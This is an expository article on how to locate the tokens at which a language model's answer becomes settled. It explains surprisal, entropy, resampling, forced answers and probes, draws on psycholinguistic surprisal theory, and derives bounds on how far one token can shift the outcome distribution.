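# Which tokens carry a language model's commitment to an answer, and how to locate them

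## What does it mean for a model to decide at a token?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one and adds it to the text. At most steps one continuation is nearly certain, because grammar, spelling or an earlier statement leaves little room for others. At a few steps several continuations have a real chance. Researchers have asked whether a model's answer settles at those few uncertain steps. This matters in practice because people who supervise AI systems need to find the turning points in transcripts far too long to read in full.

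To test the idea, we need a measurable definition of "the answer settles", and there are at least four candidates. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example we can use to try all four. Someone asks a model who the current British head of state is. The model first writes either "The current year is 2021" or "The current year is 2024". Elizabeth II died in September 2022, so 2021 leads to the answer "Queen Elizabeth" and 2024 leads to "King Charles".

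### How a model writes

A token is a word or part of a word, often with the neighbouring space attached. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A model may well split a year into two tokens, but we treat each year here as one to keep the arithmetic simple.

The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far. Suppose that after "The current year is" the model assigns 2024 a probability of 1/2, and 2021 and 2023 a probability of 1/4 each. The numbers in this example, here and below, are invented. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so it always picks 2024. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks 2021 in one run out of four on average.

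A setting called temperature controls how close sampling is to greedy choice. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of 2024 from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers that of 2021 from 1/4 to 1/6. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy choice.

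The sentence about the year is part of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Users once had to elicit this reasoning with worked examples in the prompt. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, developers now train models to produce it by default. The model writes it token by token, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a wrong year in the reasoning can produce a wrong monarch in the answer.

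### Surprisal and entropy

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, define surprisal as the negative logarithm of a token's probability, given the tokens before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | text so far)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero.

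| Year the model writes | Probability | Surprisal | Answer that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1/2 | 1 bit | King Charles |
| 2021 | 1/4 | 2 bits | Queen Elizabeth |
| 2023 | 1/4 | 2 bits | King Charles |

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, with each token weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p(w) × surprisal(w) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) also defines entropy as the expected value of a word's surprisal. The entropy after "The current year is" is fixed at 1.5 bits before the model writes a year, while the surprisal is 1 or 2 bits, depending on which year it writes. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) makes the same distinction for human readers, associating surprisal with reacting to a word after seeing it and entropy with preparing for the word in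 advance.

Entropy and surprisal can differ a great deal at the same position. Suppose the model has reached "the British head of state is Queen" and gives "Elizabeth" a probability of 0.99 and one other name the remaining 0.01. The entropy of this position is about 0.08 bits. "Elizabeth" has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, but if the other name is drawn, it has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Searching a transcript for high-entropy positions will miss this one in every run, while searching for high-surprisal tokens will find it in about one run out of a hundred. Shah and colleagues introduce surprisal as a way of quantifying a model's uncertainty, which is common usage but a little loose, because an improbable token can turn up where the model was hardly uncertain.

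The same sentence also has different surprisals under different models, and Shah and colleagues warn that modest changes in the wording of the context can shift the values substantially. Surprisal measures only how improbable a token was, not its effect on the answer. In the table, 2021 and 2023 each have a surprisal of 2 bits, but only 2021 changes the monarch.

### Four things that "decided" can mean

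Saying that a model "has decided" is a figure of speech and need not imply any deliberation. Researchers use this phrase, or similar ones, for four different observations, which can be compared using one complete chain of thought: "The question concerns the present head of state. The current year is 2021. The monarch in that year is the elder daughter of George VI. So the answer is Queen Elizabeth."

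The simplest thing to observe is whether the next token is nearly certain. This is easy to check because the model computes token probabilities as it generates text, but it measures certainty about the next token, not about the answer. After "The current year", the token "is" is almost guaranteed, but the monarch is still entirely open. After "2021", the monarch may be fixed even though the model could as easily write a comma as a full stop. Almost every token near the end of a text is certain, which is one of Bigelow and colleagues' main objections to judging a model's confidence by its last few tokens. By the time the model writes "Elizabeth", the earlier text has left hardly any alternative, so the token's high probability doesn't show that the model could have written a different year. Certainty about tokens guarantees the answer only if it extends to every token still to come.

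Resampling looks at the answer directly. The researcher cuts the text at some point, lets the model continue it many times from there, and counts the final answers. The shares of the different answers make up the outcome distribution at that point. In this sense the model has decided when all the continuations reach the same answer. Bigelow and colleagues compute the outcome distribution before a token by averaging over the tokens that could come next:

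outcome distribution before the token = Σ p(w) × (outcome distribution after w)

If 2021 always leads to Queen Elizabeth and the other two years always lead to King Charles, Queen Elizabeth's share of the outcomes before the year is written is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0, or 25%. After the model writes 2021, it is 100%. A decision point is a token or sentence after which the outcome distribution differs sharply from the one before it, so the year is a decision point in this example. Bigelow and colleagues call such tokens forking tokens and search for them in ordinary model output. The method requires sampling, because greedy decoding from the same cut would give the same text every time. It also requires many samples, because if 5% of continuations would reach a different answer, a set of thirty will miss that answer about one time in five.

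It takes less work to cut the reasoning short and force the model to answer at once. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning after each sentence, add the marker that ends it and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete the answer by greedy decoding. They measure confidence as the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. The first token distinguishes "King" from "Queen" but not "King Charles" from "King William", so they discard texts in which two different answers begin with the same token. The commitment boundary is their name for the sentence after which this confidence rises most. Here, a model counts as having decided once its forced answer matches its final answer and keeps matching it at every later cut.

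A forced answer can differ from resampled answers because forcing cuts off the rest of the model's reasoning. A model stopped just after "2021" has not yet connected the date with a reign, so it may still answer "King Charles", even though every uninterrupted continuation would reach Queen Elizabeth. A forced answer also doesn't show what produced it. *Drop the Act* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful reasoning, treats whether the written steps caused the answer as a separate question from whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. A model can add a long, useless restatement to a valid proof or stop promptly after an invalid one.

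The last observation comes from inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token and in every layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from these activations. For the head-of-state question, they might train a probe on many similar questions to read off which monarch the model will name. In this sense, the model has decided when a probe can read the answer. Scalena and colleagues instead train a probe that takes the activations at the end of each sentence and predicts whether the model has no firm guess yet, a temporary guess or its final one.

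Researchers usually evaluate probes and other predictors of wrong answers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one.

A probe can find an answer that the model is not about to give. Dalton (2026) points out in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that an early reading doesn't establish whether the model would currently give that answer if asked, whether the preference would survive the reasoning still to come, or whether the feature that the probe reads has any causal part in the output. When the year is sampled, no probe can read which year the random draw will produce before the model writes it. If the probe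 reads "Queen Elizabeth" at that point, perhaps because so much of the training text dates from her reign, it will match the model's answer on runs where the model goes on to write 2021 but not on runs where it writes 2024.

Here is how the four observations might fall out along the example text.

| Cut after | Next token | Continuations reaching Queen Elizabeth | Forced answer | Probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
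| the question itself | open | 25% | Queen Elizabeth | Queen Elizabeth |
| "…the present head of state." | nearly certain | 25% | King Charles | Queen Elizabeth |
| "The current year is 2021." | open | 100% | King Charles | Queen Elizabeth |
| "…elder daughter of George VI." | nearly certain | 100% | Queen Elizabeth | Queen Elizabeth |

The probe indicates that the model had its answer before it wrote a word, while resampling indicates that it decided at the year, and the forced answer indicates that it decided one sentence after that. The model's certainty about the next token rises and falls independently of all three measures.

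### Available and stable answers

The forced answer in the table is Queen Elizabeth at first, then changes, and later returns to Queen Elizabeth. So an answer can be available without being stable. It is available if the model would give it when forced to answer now, and stable if the model would also give it at every later cut. Dalton makes this distinction explicitly, and it matters because some published definitions of the moment of commitment require only that the answer be available, while others require that it be stable.

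*Drop the Act* places the commitment point where the correct answer first becomes available. The correct answer today is King Charles, so the model would commit at the opening sentence of the example text, even though it ends with a wrong answer. Dalton counts a model as committed only from the point where its answer is correct at every later cut. *Settle* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to stop reasoning, uses the same criterion, by which the model never commits in this text. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues ignore correctness and look for the last change of forced answer, which here comes with the sentence about George VI. They also treat a brief departure from an answer as noise, and offer a smoothing rule that counts a new answer only after it has held for a set number of sentences. If that number is three, the rule ignores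 the two appearances of King Charles, and the model counts as committed to Queen Elizabeth from the start.

Datta and colleagues use the smoothing rule because they want a test that works while the model is still writing. Nobody can know that an answer is stable until the text is finished, so the test can use only the text written so far. With or without smoothing, it examines only the one text that the model happened to write, and misses other continuations that only resampling would reveal. In the example, the smoothed forced answer is Queen Elizabeth from the start, although three quarters of the continuations from that same start end with King Charles.

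## What does surprisal explain about human readers and speakers?

Surprisal theory was first developed for human readers in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. It holds that the effort needed to process a word is proportional to the word's surprisal. On one version of the theory, the words that surprise a reader most also change the reader's interpretation most. If that is right, it gives some reason to look for a model's decisions at its improbable tokens, but only as far as a model writing text resembles a person reading or speaking.

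### Where a garden-path sentence becomes hard

Hale (2001) proposed the theory in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. He used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. His parser keeps every structure that fits the words so far, each with a probability, and drops those that the next word rules out. Dividing the total probability of the structures before the word by the total after it gives one over the word's probability, and the logarithm of that ratio is the word's surprisal.

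His main example is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". Then "fell" forces a different reading, in which someone raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader astray. Hale wrote a grammar of fourteen rules for it and estimated the important probabilities from a sample of newspaper text. In that sample, noun phrases with a clause of this kind attached were about seven times rarer than simple ones like "the horse". The parser then gave these values:

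| Word | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|
| The | 0 |
| horse | 1 |
| raced | 0.19 |
| past | 0.06 |
| the | 0 |
| barn | 1 |
| fell | 5.91 |

The small values mostly reflect the tiny vocabulary. "Horse" and "barn" have one bit of surprisal each because they are the only two nouns. Surprisal is higher at "fell" because the structures that allow it held only about a sixtieth of the probability before that word. The main-verb reading then drops to zero probability. The parser never reinterprets "raced", since it has kept both readings from that word on. So the ambiguity begins at "raced", which has almost no surprisal, and the difficulty comes four words later.

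Extra words can prepare a reader for a surprising word later in the sentence. Hale compared "The banker told about the buy-back resigned" with "The banker who was told about the buy-back resigned". Adding "who was" lowers the peak surprisal, at "resigned", from 6.68 to 5.88 bits, but the two added words carry about 3.5 bits each, so the sentence's total surprisal rises.

### Surprisal as a change of belief

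Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, began with a different quantity, the size of the change in a reader's beliefs, and proved that it equals surprisal. In his account, the reader assigns a probability to every complete structure the sentence might turn out to have. A complete structure consists of the full string of words plus at least some further information, such as a grammatical analysis. Each new word changes these probabilities, and Levy measures the change by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

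change of belief = Σ P_after(T) × log₂ [P_after(T) / P_before(T)]

The sum runs over every structure T that is still possible after the word.

The proof is short. A new word eliminates the structures that don't contain it at that point, and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up to sum to 1. If the remaining structures had a total probability of p, each one's probability is multiplied by 1/p. The formula therefore averages the same value, log₂(1/p), for every structure. This is the word's surprisal, because p is also the probability of the word. At "fell", the remaining structures had a total probability of 1/60, so each became sixty times more probable, and the surprisal is log₂ 60, or about 5.91.

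This equality holds only under certain conditions. Every structure has to contain the words, so that a word either fits a structure or rules it out. The context outside the sentence has to stay fixed while the reader processes the word. If a listener hears "fell" and at the same moment sees a horse on the ground, some surviving structures may gain more probability than others, and the proof fails. The reader also has to keep track of every possible structure. People may well track only a few, but Levy cites research on computer parsing in which a small number of analyses hold most of the probability, and he expects the equality to be approximately true in that case.

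Levy assumes, without proof, that a bigger change of belief takes more effort. One of his reviewers objected that updating probabilities need not take more work when they change more. Levy replied that the brain plausibly represents these probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes would use more resources. This is a reasonable guess about the brain, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

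These beliefs are about complete structures, which include the exact wording. A reader who meets "sofa" where "couch" was far more likely therefore revises their beliefs about which sentence they are reading a lot, but barely revises their beliefs about what it means. Similarly, a token in a model's output can be very improbable without changing the answer, like the year 2023 in the head-of-state example.

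Hale later proposed a second measure, the entropy reduction hypothesis. As Levy describes it, the difficulty of a word depends on how much it changes the reader's uncertainty about the complete analysis of the sentence. This uncertainty is the entropy over whole analyses, rather than over the next word. Levy notes that this measure and surprisal need not be related. For example, suppose a reader gives one analysis a probability of 90% and eight others 1.25% each, and the next word rules out the most likely one. The word has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but it raises the reader's uncertainty from about 0.8 bits to 3 bits, because eight equally likely analyses remain.

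### What reading times show

If effort is proportional to surprisal, each halving of a word's probability should add the same amount of reading time, even among very unlikely words. In a simpler theory, readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong. Average reading time would then depend linearly on the word's probability, and a one-in-a-thousand word would take almost as long as a one-in-a-million word, because readers would almost never guess either.

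Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, tested these predictions on two sets of data. The first came from tracking the eye movements of ten people who each read 51,502 words of British newspaper text. The second came from 35 students who read short passages by pressing a button to reveal each word. Smith and Levy estimated word probabilities with a trigram model, which predicts a word mainly from the two words before it. They then fitted a curve that could take almost any shape to 166,522 eye-tracking reading times and 51,552 button-press reading times, controlling for word length and frequency.

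In both the eye-tracking and button-press data, reading time rose linearly with surprisal, from nearly certain words down to words with a probability of one in a million. Adding a squared term did not improve the fit. Nine of the ten eye-tracking participants showed the effect individually. In the eye-tracking data, the delay began at the surprising word and extended to the following word, while in the button-press data it began only at the following word and lasted until the third following word.

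The straight line is strong evidence against guessing, but it doesn't establish that readers update beliefs in the way Levy describes. Smith and Levy offer another explanation, in which people process a word in fragments, such as "can" and then "dy" for "candy". The word's probability is the product of the fragments' probabilities, and its processing time is the sum of their processing times. As the number of fragments grows, total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability, almost regardless of how the time for a single fragment depends on its probability. A model of how people recognize words by sight predicts the same curve.

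Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) reached the same result in a much larger study, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*. They analysed over 2.2 million data points from six datasets, using five language models that ranged from a table of word-sequence counts to GPT-3. Surprisal predicted reading times better than raw probability did, and a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time fit better overall than one using any other power of surprisal they tried. Some other powers came close, though, and the best one varied with the dataset and the model.

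Surprisal reliably affects reading, but it is one influence among several, and its effect is modest. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal added about 2.1% to reading time. The effect shrank when participants had to do a second task while reading, so it depends partly on the reader's attention.

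### Speakers, peaks and pauses

A model generating text is more like a speaker than a reader, because it produces the words. The best-known hypothesis about surprisal in production is uniform information density. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that speakers spread surprisal as evenly as the grammar allows. Researchers have applied it to syllable length, shortened words and the omission of optional words. For example, English speakers can say either "She believed the witness had lied" or "She believed that the witness had lied". The word "that" signals a coming clause, so it should make "had" less surprising. The hypothesis predicts that speakers will include "that" more often when the clause would otherwise be surprising.

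One proposal is that speakers spread surprisal evenly to make things easier for the listener, but this works only if effort grows faster than surprisal. Suppose two words carry 8 bits in total. If effort is proportional to surprisal, an even split of 4 and 4 takes as much effort as 8 and 0. If effort grows with the square of surprisal, the even split takes 32 units of effort and the uneven one 64. Smith and Levy found no sign that effort grows faster than surprisal, and Shain and colleagues found no consistent sign of it across their datasets. The reading data therefore give this explanation little support, although a slight curve is hard to exclude and speakers might even out surprisal for other reasons.

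Surprisal is far from uniform across longer texts. Tsipidi and colleagues found that it rises and falls regularly in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese texts. The pattern was especially clear when they matched its period to the length of elementary discourse units, the clause-like segments into which linguists divide a text. Some of a token's surprisal therefore depends on its position in the passage's structure. Peaks in any long text, including a model's reasoning, call for careful interpretation, since some may recur only because one segment has ended and another has begun.

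Pauses give more direct evidence of what speakers are doing. In 1958 the psychologist Frieda Goldman-Eisler reported that pauses in spontaneous speech tend to come before words that other people find hard to guess from the context. Readers slow down after meeting an unexpected word, but these pauses come before the speaker has said it, so they probably reflect the work of choosing or finding the word.

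A language model has no equivalent of that pause, because it does about the same amount of computation for an improbable token as for an almost certain one. An improbable token can also be the result of a random draw. A model can, however, write more reasoning before it answers, and some researchers compare the length of that reasoning with human response times. Shah and colleagues consider this comparison promising but warn that longer reasoning need not reflect the same mental process, and that some of its tokens may only reflect style or instructions.

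Human speakers usually know roughly what they mean before they say it. Someone who says "The horse raced past the barn fell" intended all along to talk about a horse that somebody raced. The surprisal at "fell" reflects the listener's experience of discovering what the speaker had settled at least four words earlier. If a model samples the same sentence and gives "fell" a probability of one in sixty after "barn", the sentence could still have ended with "raced" as its main verb until "fell" was sampled. In this respect surprisal fits the model better than the speaker, because it can mark where the model's text actually takes one course rather than another.

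### Which model, which units, which mechanism?

Language models that predict text more accurately often don't give better estimates of what people find surprising. In the study by Shain and colleagues, the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters and predicts text more accurately. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen some of the test passages in training, which would make words that surprised human readers predictable to the model. Even without that problem, a large model's predictions differ from readers' expectations, because the model can learn far more about which words follow which than any reader has.

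Surprisal fails in the other direction on garden-path sentences, by underestimating how much they slow readers down. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 120 pairs of sentences that over 2,000 people had read, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" and "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then predicted the extra delay around "remained" in the first, ambiguous version. They did this for every layer of every model, by converting each layer's activations into next-word probabilities. All the layers predicted too small a delay, but later layers came closer than early ones. By contrast, earlier research had found that early layers fit ordinary reading better.

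This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a language model as a stand-in for a human reader. Recovering from a wrong interpretation seems to involve work that surprisal doesn't capture, and Hale's parser doesn't capture it either, because it never reinterprets anything. The problem is much less serious for studying a model's own output, because the relevant probabilities are the model's own. The mismatch returns only if researchers score one model's transcript with another model.

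Another difficulty is choosing the units, because readers see words but models assign probabilities to tokens. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, give the example of "don't", which GPT-2 splits into "don" and "'t", while a standard scheme in linguistics splits it into "do" and "n't". Researchers usually add up the surprisals of the tokens in a word. This sum gives the surprisal of the word's characters but omits the probability that the word ends after them. For example, "cat" could have continued as "cats".

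Kiegeland and colleagues tested tokens, single characters and two definitions of a word as units of text, using eye-tracking data from 46 readers. Surprisal helped to predict how long people looked at words, but did not significantly help for single characters. For words divided at spaces, the result for the first glance depended on whether the analysis attached each space to the word before or after it. They conclude that researchers should choose units to suit the question instead of accepting the units produced by the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

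Tokens are a natural unit for studying the model itself, because it generates text in tokens, but the choice of unit still affects where surprisal peaks appear. A word with a surprisal of 6 bits might be one token of 6 bits or two tokens of 3 bits each. A search for tokens above 5 bits would find the word in the first case and miss it in the second, though the word is equally improbable in both.

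The most fundamental objection to surprisal is that it doesn't specify a mechanism. Levy considers it an advantage that any two systems with the same word probabilities predict the same reading difficulty, however they arrive at those probabilities. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, see this as a weakness when the probabilities come from a large neural network. They compared GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa with the words people chose to complete unfinished sentences. GPT-2 and Pythia produced very similar final probabilities (correlation 0.92) but reached them differently. Pythia's top predictions in its early layers were mostly strings of code symbols, while GPT-2's were already mostly common words. A good fit to human data can't show which of these processes, if either, resembles what people do.

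Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also point to an error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a popular collection of reading times and one of the sources Shain and colleagues used. Its button-press data turned out in 2025 to be shifted by one word, though researchers had been reporting successful surprisal analyses of those data for years. The analyses may have succeeded partly because delays in this kind of task spill over onto later words, as Smith and Levy found. Even so, a theory about effort at particular words should have made the error easier to notice. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues would keep surprisal theory, but they want researchers to say which features of a model they consider cognitively plausible and to test those features.

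The objection also applies to language models. A high surprisal shows that a token was improbable, but it does not explain how the model computed that probability. Levy's equality still holds, because it is a theorem about probabilities and does not depend on a particular mechanism. It fits a model that samples its own text more exactly than it fits a reader. The next-token probabilities together determine the probability of every complete text the model could write. As long as there is no outside input, each new token rules out some of those texts and raises the probability of all the others by the same factor.

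## How far can one token move the answer?

Levy's equality applies to complete texts, but many texts can end in the same answer. A token's surprisal therefore sets an upper limit on how far the token moves the answer, but doesn't measure the movement itself. The derivation below adapts Levy's equality to answers, using only Bayes' rule and the rule for averaging outcome distributions.

### The limit in percentage points

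As with the year, the outcome distribution before any token is the average of the distributions after each possible next token, weighted by those tokens' probabilities. This is exact for any model that samples its own text, because every continuation begins with one of those tokens. The more probable a token is, the more the average already reflects it, and the less the distribution can change when the model writes it.

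To make this precise, we need a distance between two outcome distributions. Total variation distance adds up the differences between their shares for each answer and halves the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Halving the summed differences avoids double counting, because other answers lose whatever share one answer gains. When Queen Elizabeth's share rises from 25% to 100%, King Charles's falls from 75% to zero, so the distance is 0.75.

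Suppose the model writes a token w that had probability q. Let P_w be the outcome distribution after w, and R the average outcome distribution after all the other tokens. Then:

P_before = q × P_w + (1 − q) × R

P_w − P_before = (1 − q) × (P_w − R)

Subtracting both sides of the first line from P_w gives the second. So the shift equals 1 − q times the distance between P_w and R. Since that distance is at most 1, the token shifts the outcome distribution by at most 1 − q.

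In the head-of-state example, 2021 has a probability of 1/4 and shifts the outcome distribution by 0.75. This is the maximum for a token with that probability, and 2021 reaches it because no other year leads to Queen Elizabeth. The year 2023 has the same probability but shifts the distribution by only 0.25. In a real example from Bigelow and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a 54% probability of starting its numerical answer to a physics question with "9" and a 29% probability of starting it with "8". Writing "9" could therefore shift the outcome distribution by at most 46 percentage points, and writing "8" by at most 71.

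The limit applies to how far writing a token moves the outcome distribution, but not to the distance between two alternative tokens' outcome distributions, which Bigelow and colleagues also measure. If a token with a 1% chance always leads to one answer and the only alternative always leads to another, the distance between their outcome distributions is 1, but writing the more likely token shifts the outcome distribution by only one percentage point.

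### The limit in bits

Levy measured a change of belief by relative entropy, and we can apply the same measure to answers. Let p(w | a) be the share of continuations beginning with w among all those that end in answer a. The answer comes later than the token, but Bayes' rule works in either direction:

P_after(a) / P_before(a) = p(w | a) / p(w)

In words, an answer becomes more probable if the token is more common in the continuations that reach it than in continuations generally. Now take the logarithm of both sides and average over the answers, weighting each by its probability after the token. The left side becomes the relative entropy, and the right side splits in two:

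change of belief about the answer = −log₂ p(w) − Σ P_after(a) × [−log₂ p(w | a)]

The first term on the right is the token's surprisal. The second is the average surprisal the token would still have for someone who already knew the answer, so it measures surprise about wording. This second term can't be negative, because no probability exceeds 1. The change in belief about the answer therefore can't exceed the token's surprisal.

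| Year the model writes | Surprisal | Change of belief about the monarch | Surprise about wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 bit | 0.42 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 2021 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 2023 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Average | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.69 bits |

All of the surprisal of "2021" concerns the monarch, because a reader who knew that the text would end with Queen Elizabeth would have expected that year. A reader who knew that it would end with King Charles would still have had to guess between 2023 and 2024, so only part of the surprisal of either year concerns the monarch.

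Levy's theorem is the case in which a is the whole text. The whole text determines the next token, so nothing remains for wording. The ceiling also follows directly from his theorem. The change of belief about complete texts equals the surprisal, and grouping the texts by their answers cannot increase that change because it only discards detail. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* states in its preliminaries that processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the relative entropy between them.

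The closest precedent, from research on human readers, is *The Cost of Information* (Hoover, 2024), which splits a word's surprisal into a change of belief about meaning and a remainder called reconstruction information. In one of its examples, a reader gives a meaning a probability of 1/4, and the next word rules out every other meaning, so the change of belief is 2 bits. If the word was certain under that meaning, its surprisal is also 2 bits. If the word had a 1/8 chance under that meaning, its surprisal is 5 bits, and the extra 3 bits are reconstruction information.

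Typing errors help separate surprisal from change of belief, because a misspelled word is very improbable but barely changes what a reader takes the sentence to mean. *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process* (Vigly, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that reading times for such errors followed the change of belief rather than the surprisal. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) makes the same distinction for grammar, and points out that the less predictable of two words need not cause the bigger change of belief. After "The dog chased the", "table" is far more surprising than "cat", but the two words have similar effects on a reader's beliefs about sentence structure.

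Bayes' rule also gives a limit for each answer separately. A token w with probability q can multiply the probability of an answer a by at most 1/q, because p(w | a) is at most 1. To raise an answer from 1% to 90%, a token must have a probability of 1/90 or less, which is a surprisal of at least about 6.5 bits. Raising an answer from 50% to certainty requires only 1 bit, so a token can settle an evenly balanced question without being improbable.

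### The average over possible tokens

The ceiling holds for every token the model might write, so it also holds on average. The average change of belief is the mutual information between the token and the answer, and it is at most the average surprisal, which is the position's entropy. For the year, the mutual information is 0.81 bits and the entropy is 1.5 bits.

Two invented examples show that entropy and information can be only loosely connected. In the first, a model is equally likely to begin a sentence with "so" or "thus", and the choice has no effect on what follows. In the second, the model must say which of two players won a match. It names Anna 90% of the time and Ben 10% of the time, and it never revises the name.

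| Token | Surprisal | Change of belief | Largest possible shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Anna" | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Ben" | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The name settles the answer in every run, but in nine runs out of ten its surprisal is only 0.15 bits. Entropy gives the wrong ranking here because the choice between "so" and "thus" has 1 bit of entropy, while the choice of winner has only 0.47 bits. Low entropy rules out a large average effect on the answer, but a token with high entropy may have no effect at all.

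Many real tokens presumably fall between these extremes. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example in which a model starts with a 50% probability of the right answer, then writes one of two equally likely tokens. One raises that probability to 90% and the other lowers it to 10%. Each token has a surprisal of 1 bit, changes the belief about the answer by 0.53 bits and shifts the outcome distribution by 0.4. Either token reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer, but the average probability of the right answer stays at 50%. A large shift can therefore just as easily mark where a model goes wrong as where it gets the answer right.

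### Many small shifts

A long passage of nearly certain tokens can move the answer a long way, even though each token can move it only slightly. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of a slip that leads to a wrong answer, and its answer is right if it never slips. At the start, the right answer has a probability of only about 37% (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). In a run without slips, that probability climbs to 100%, but no token raises it by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the text has no single decision point to find. Each token has a surprisal of about 0.0014 bits, and together they have about 1.44 bits, exactly the amount needed to go from the starting probability to certainty.

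The sum of 1 − q over a passage limits how far the passage can shift the outcome distribution. In this example the sum is 1, so it places no restriction on the shift. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tracks the accumulated difference between the tokens a model writes and the probabilities it gave them, and proves that the expected square of this difference equals the expected sum of 1 − q. That result concerns how much the tokens vary from run to run, regardless of the answers.

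The information that all the tokens together can provide about the answer is also limited. *IAPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, scores each token by its mutual information with the final answer. These amounts add up to the information that the whole text provides about the answer, which can't exceed the entropy of the outcome distribution at the start. For a multiple-choice question with four options, that is at most 2 bits. Suppose the model's reasoning runs to 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 bits, or 300 bits altogether. Then at least 298 of those bits, on average, are surprise about wording, which makes it very hard to find decisions by surprisal alone.

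### When the limits apply

Both limits assume that q is the token's actual sampling probability and that the continuations are sampled the same way. The limits can fail if q is calculated at a different temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 2021 falls from 1/4 to 1/6, so writing it raises Queen Elizabeth's share from 17% to 100%, a shift of 0.83. A researcher who took q from the unadjusted probabilities would expect a shift of at most 0.75. The limits also don't cover text from outside the model, such as a user's message or a web search result, because the model's probabilities don't determine that text.

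Measured outcome distributions are estimates, and their errors may explain why some reported decision points seem to exceed the limit. Bigelow and colleagues follow only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, so their averages omit rare branches. Random sampling adds further error. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 continuations for each alternative token, and independent estimates of the same outcome distribution still differed by about 0.045 on average, which is more than a token with a probability of 97% can shift the true distribution.

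### Why forced answers escape

Neither limit applies to forced answers. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 is certain to write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408". The outcome is fixed before the model writes anything, so no token can move it. But the same model might give 398 if forced to answer straight after the question, and 408 if forced to answer after "68". Its forced answer would then have gone from wrong to right over a series of tokens with zero surprisal.

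This is possible because the averaging rule doesn't hold for forced answers. To force an answer, Scalena and colleagues insert at the cut a marker and phrase that the model might never have written. The forced answer therefore need not match the average of the forced answers one token later, a match the derivation requires.

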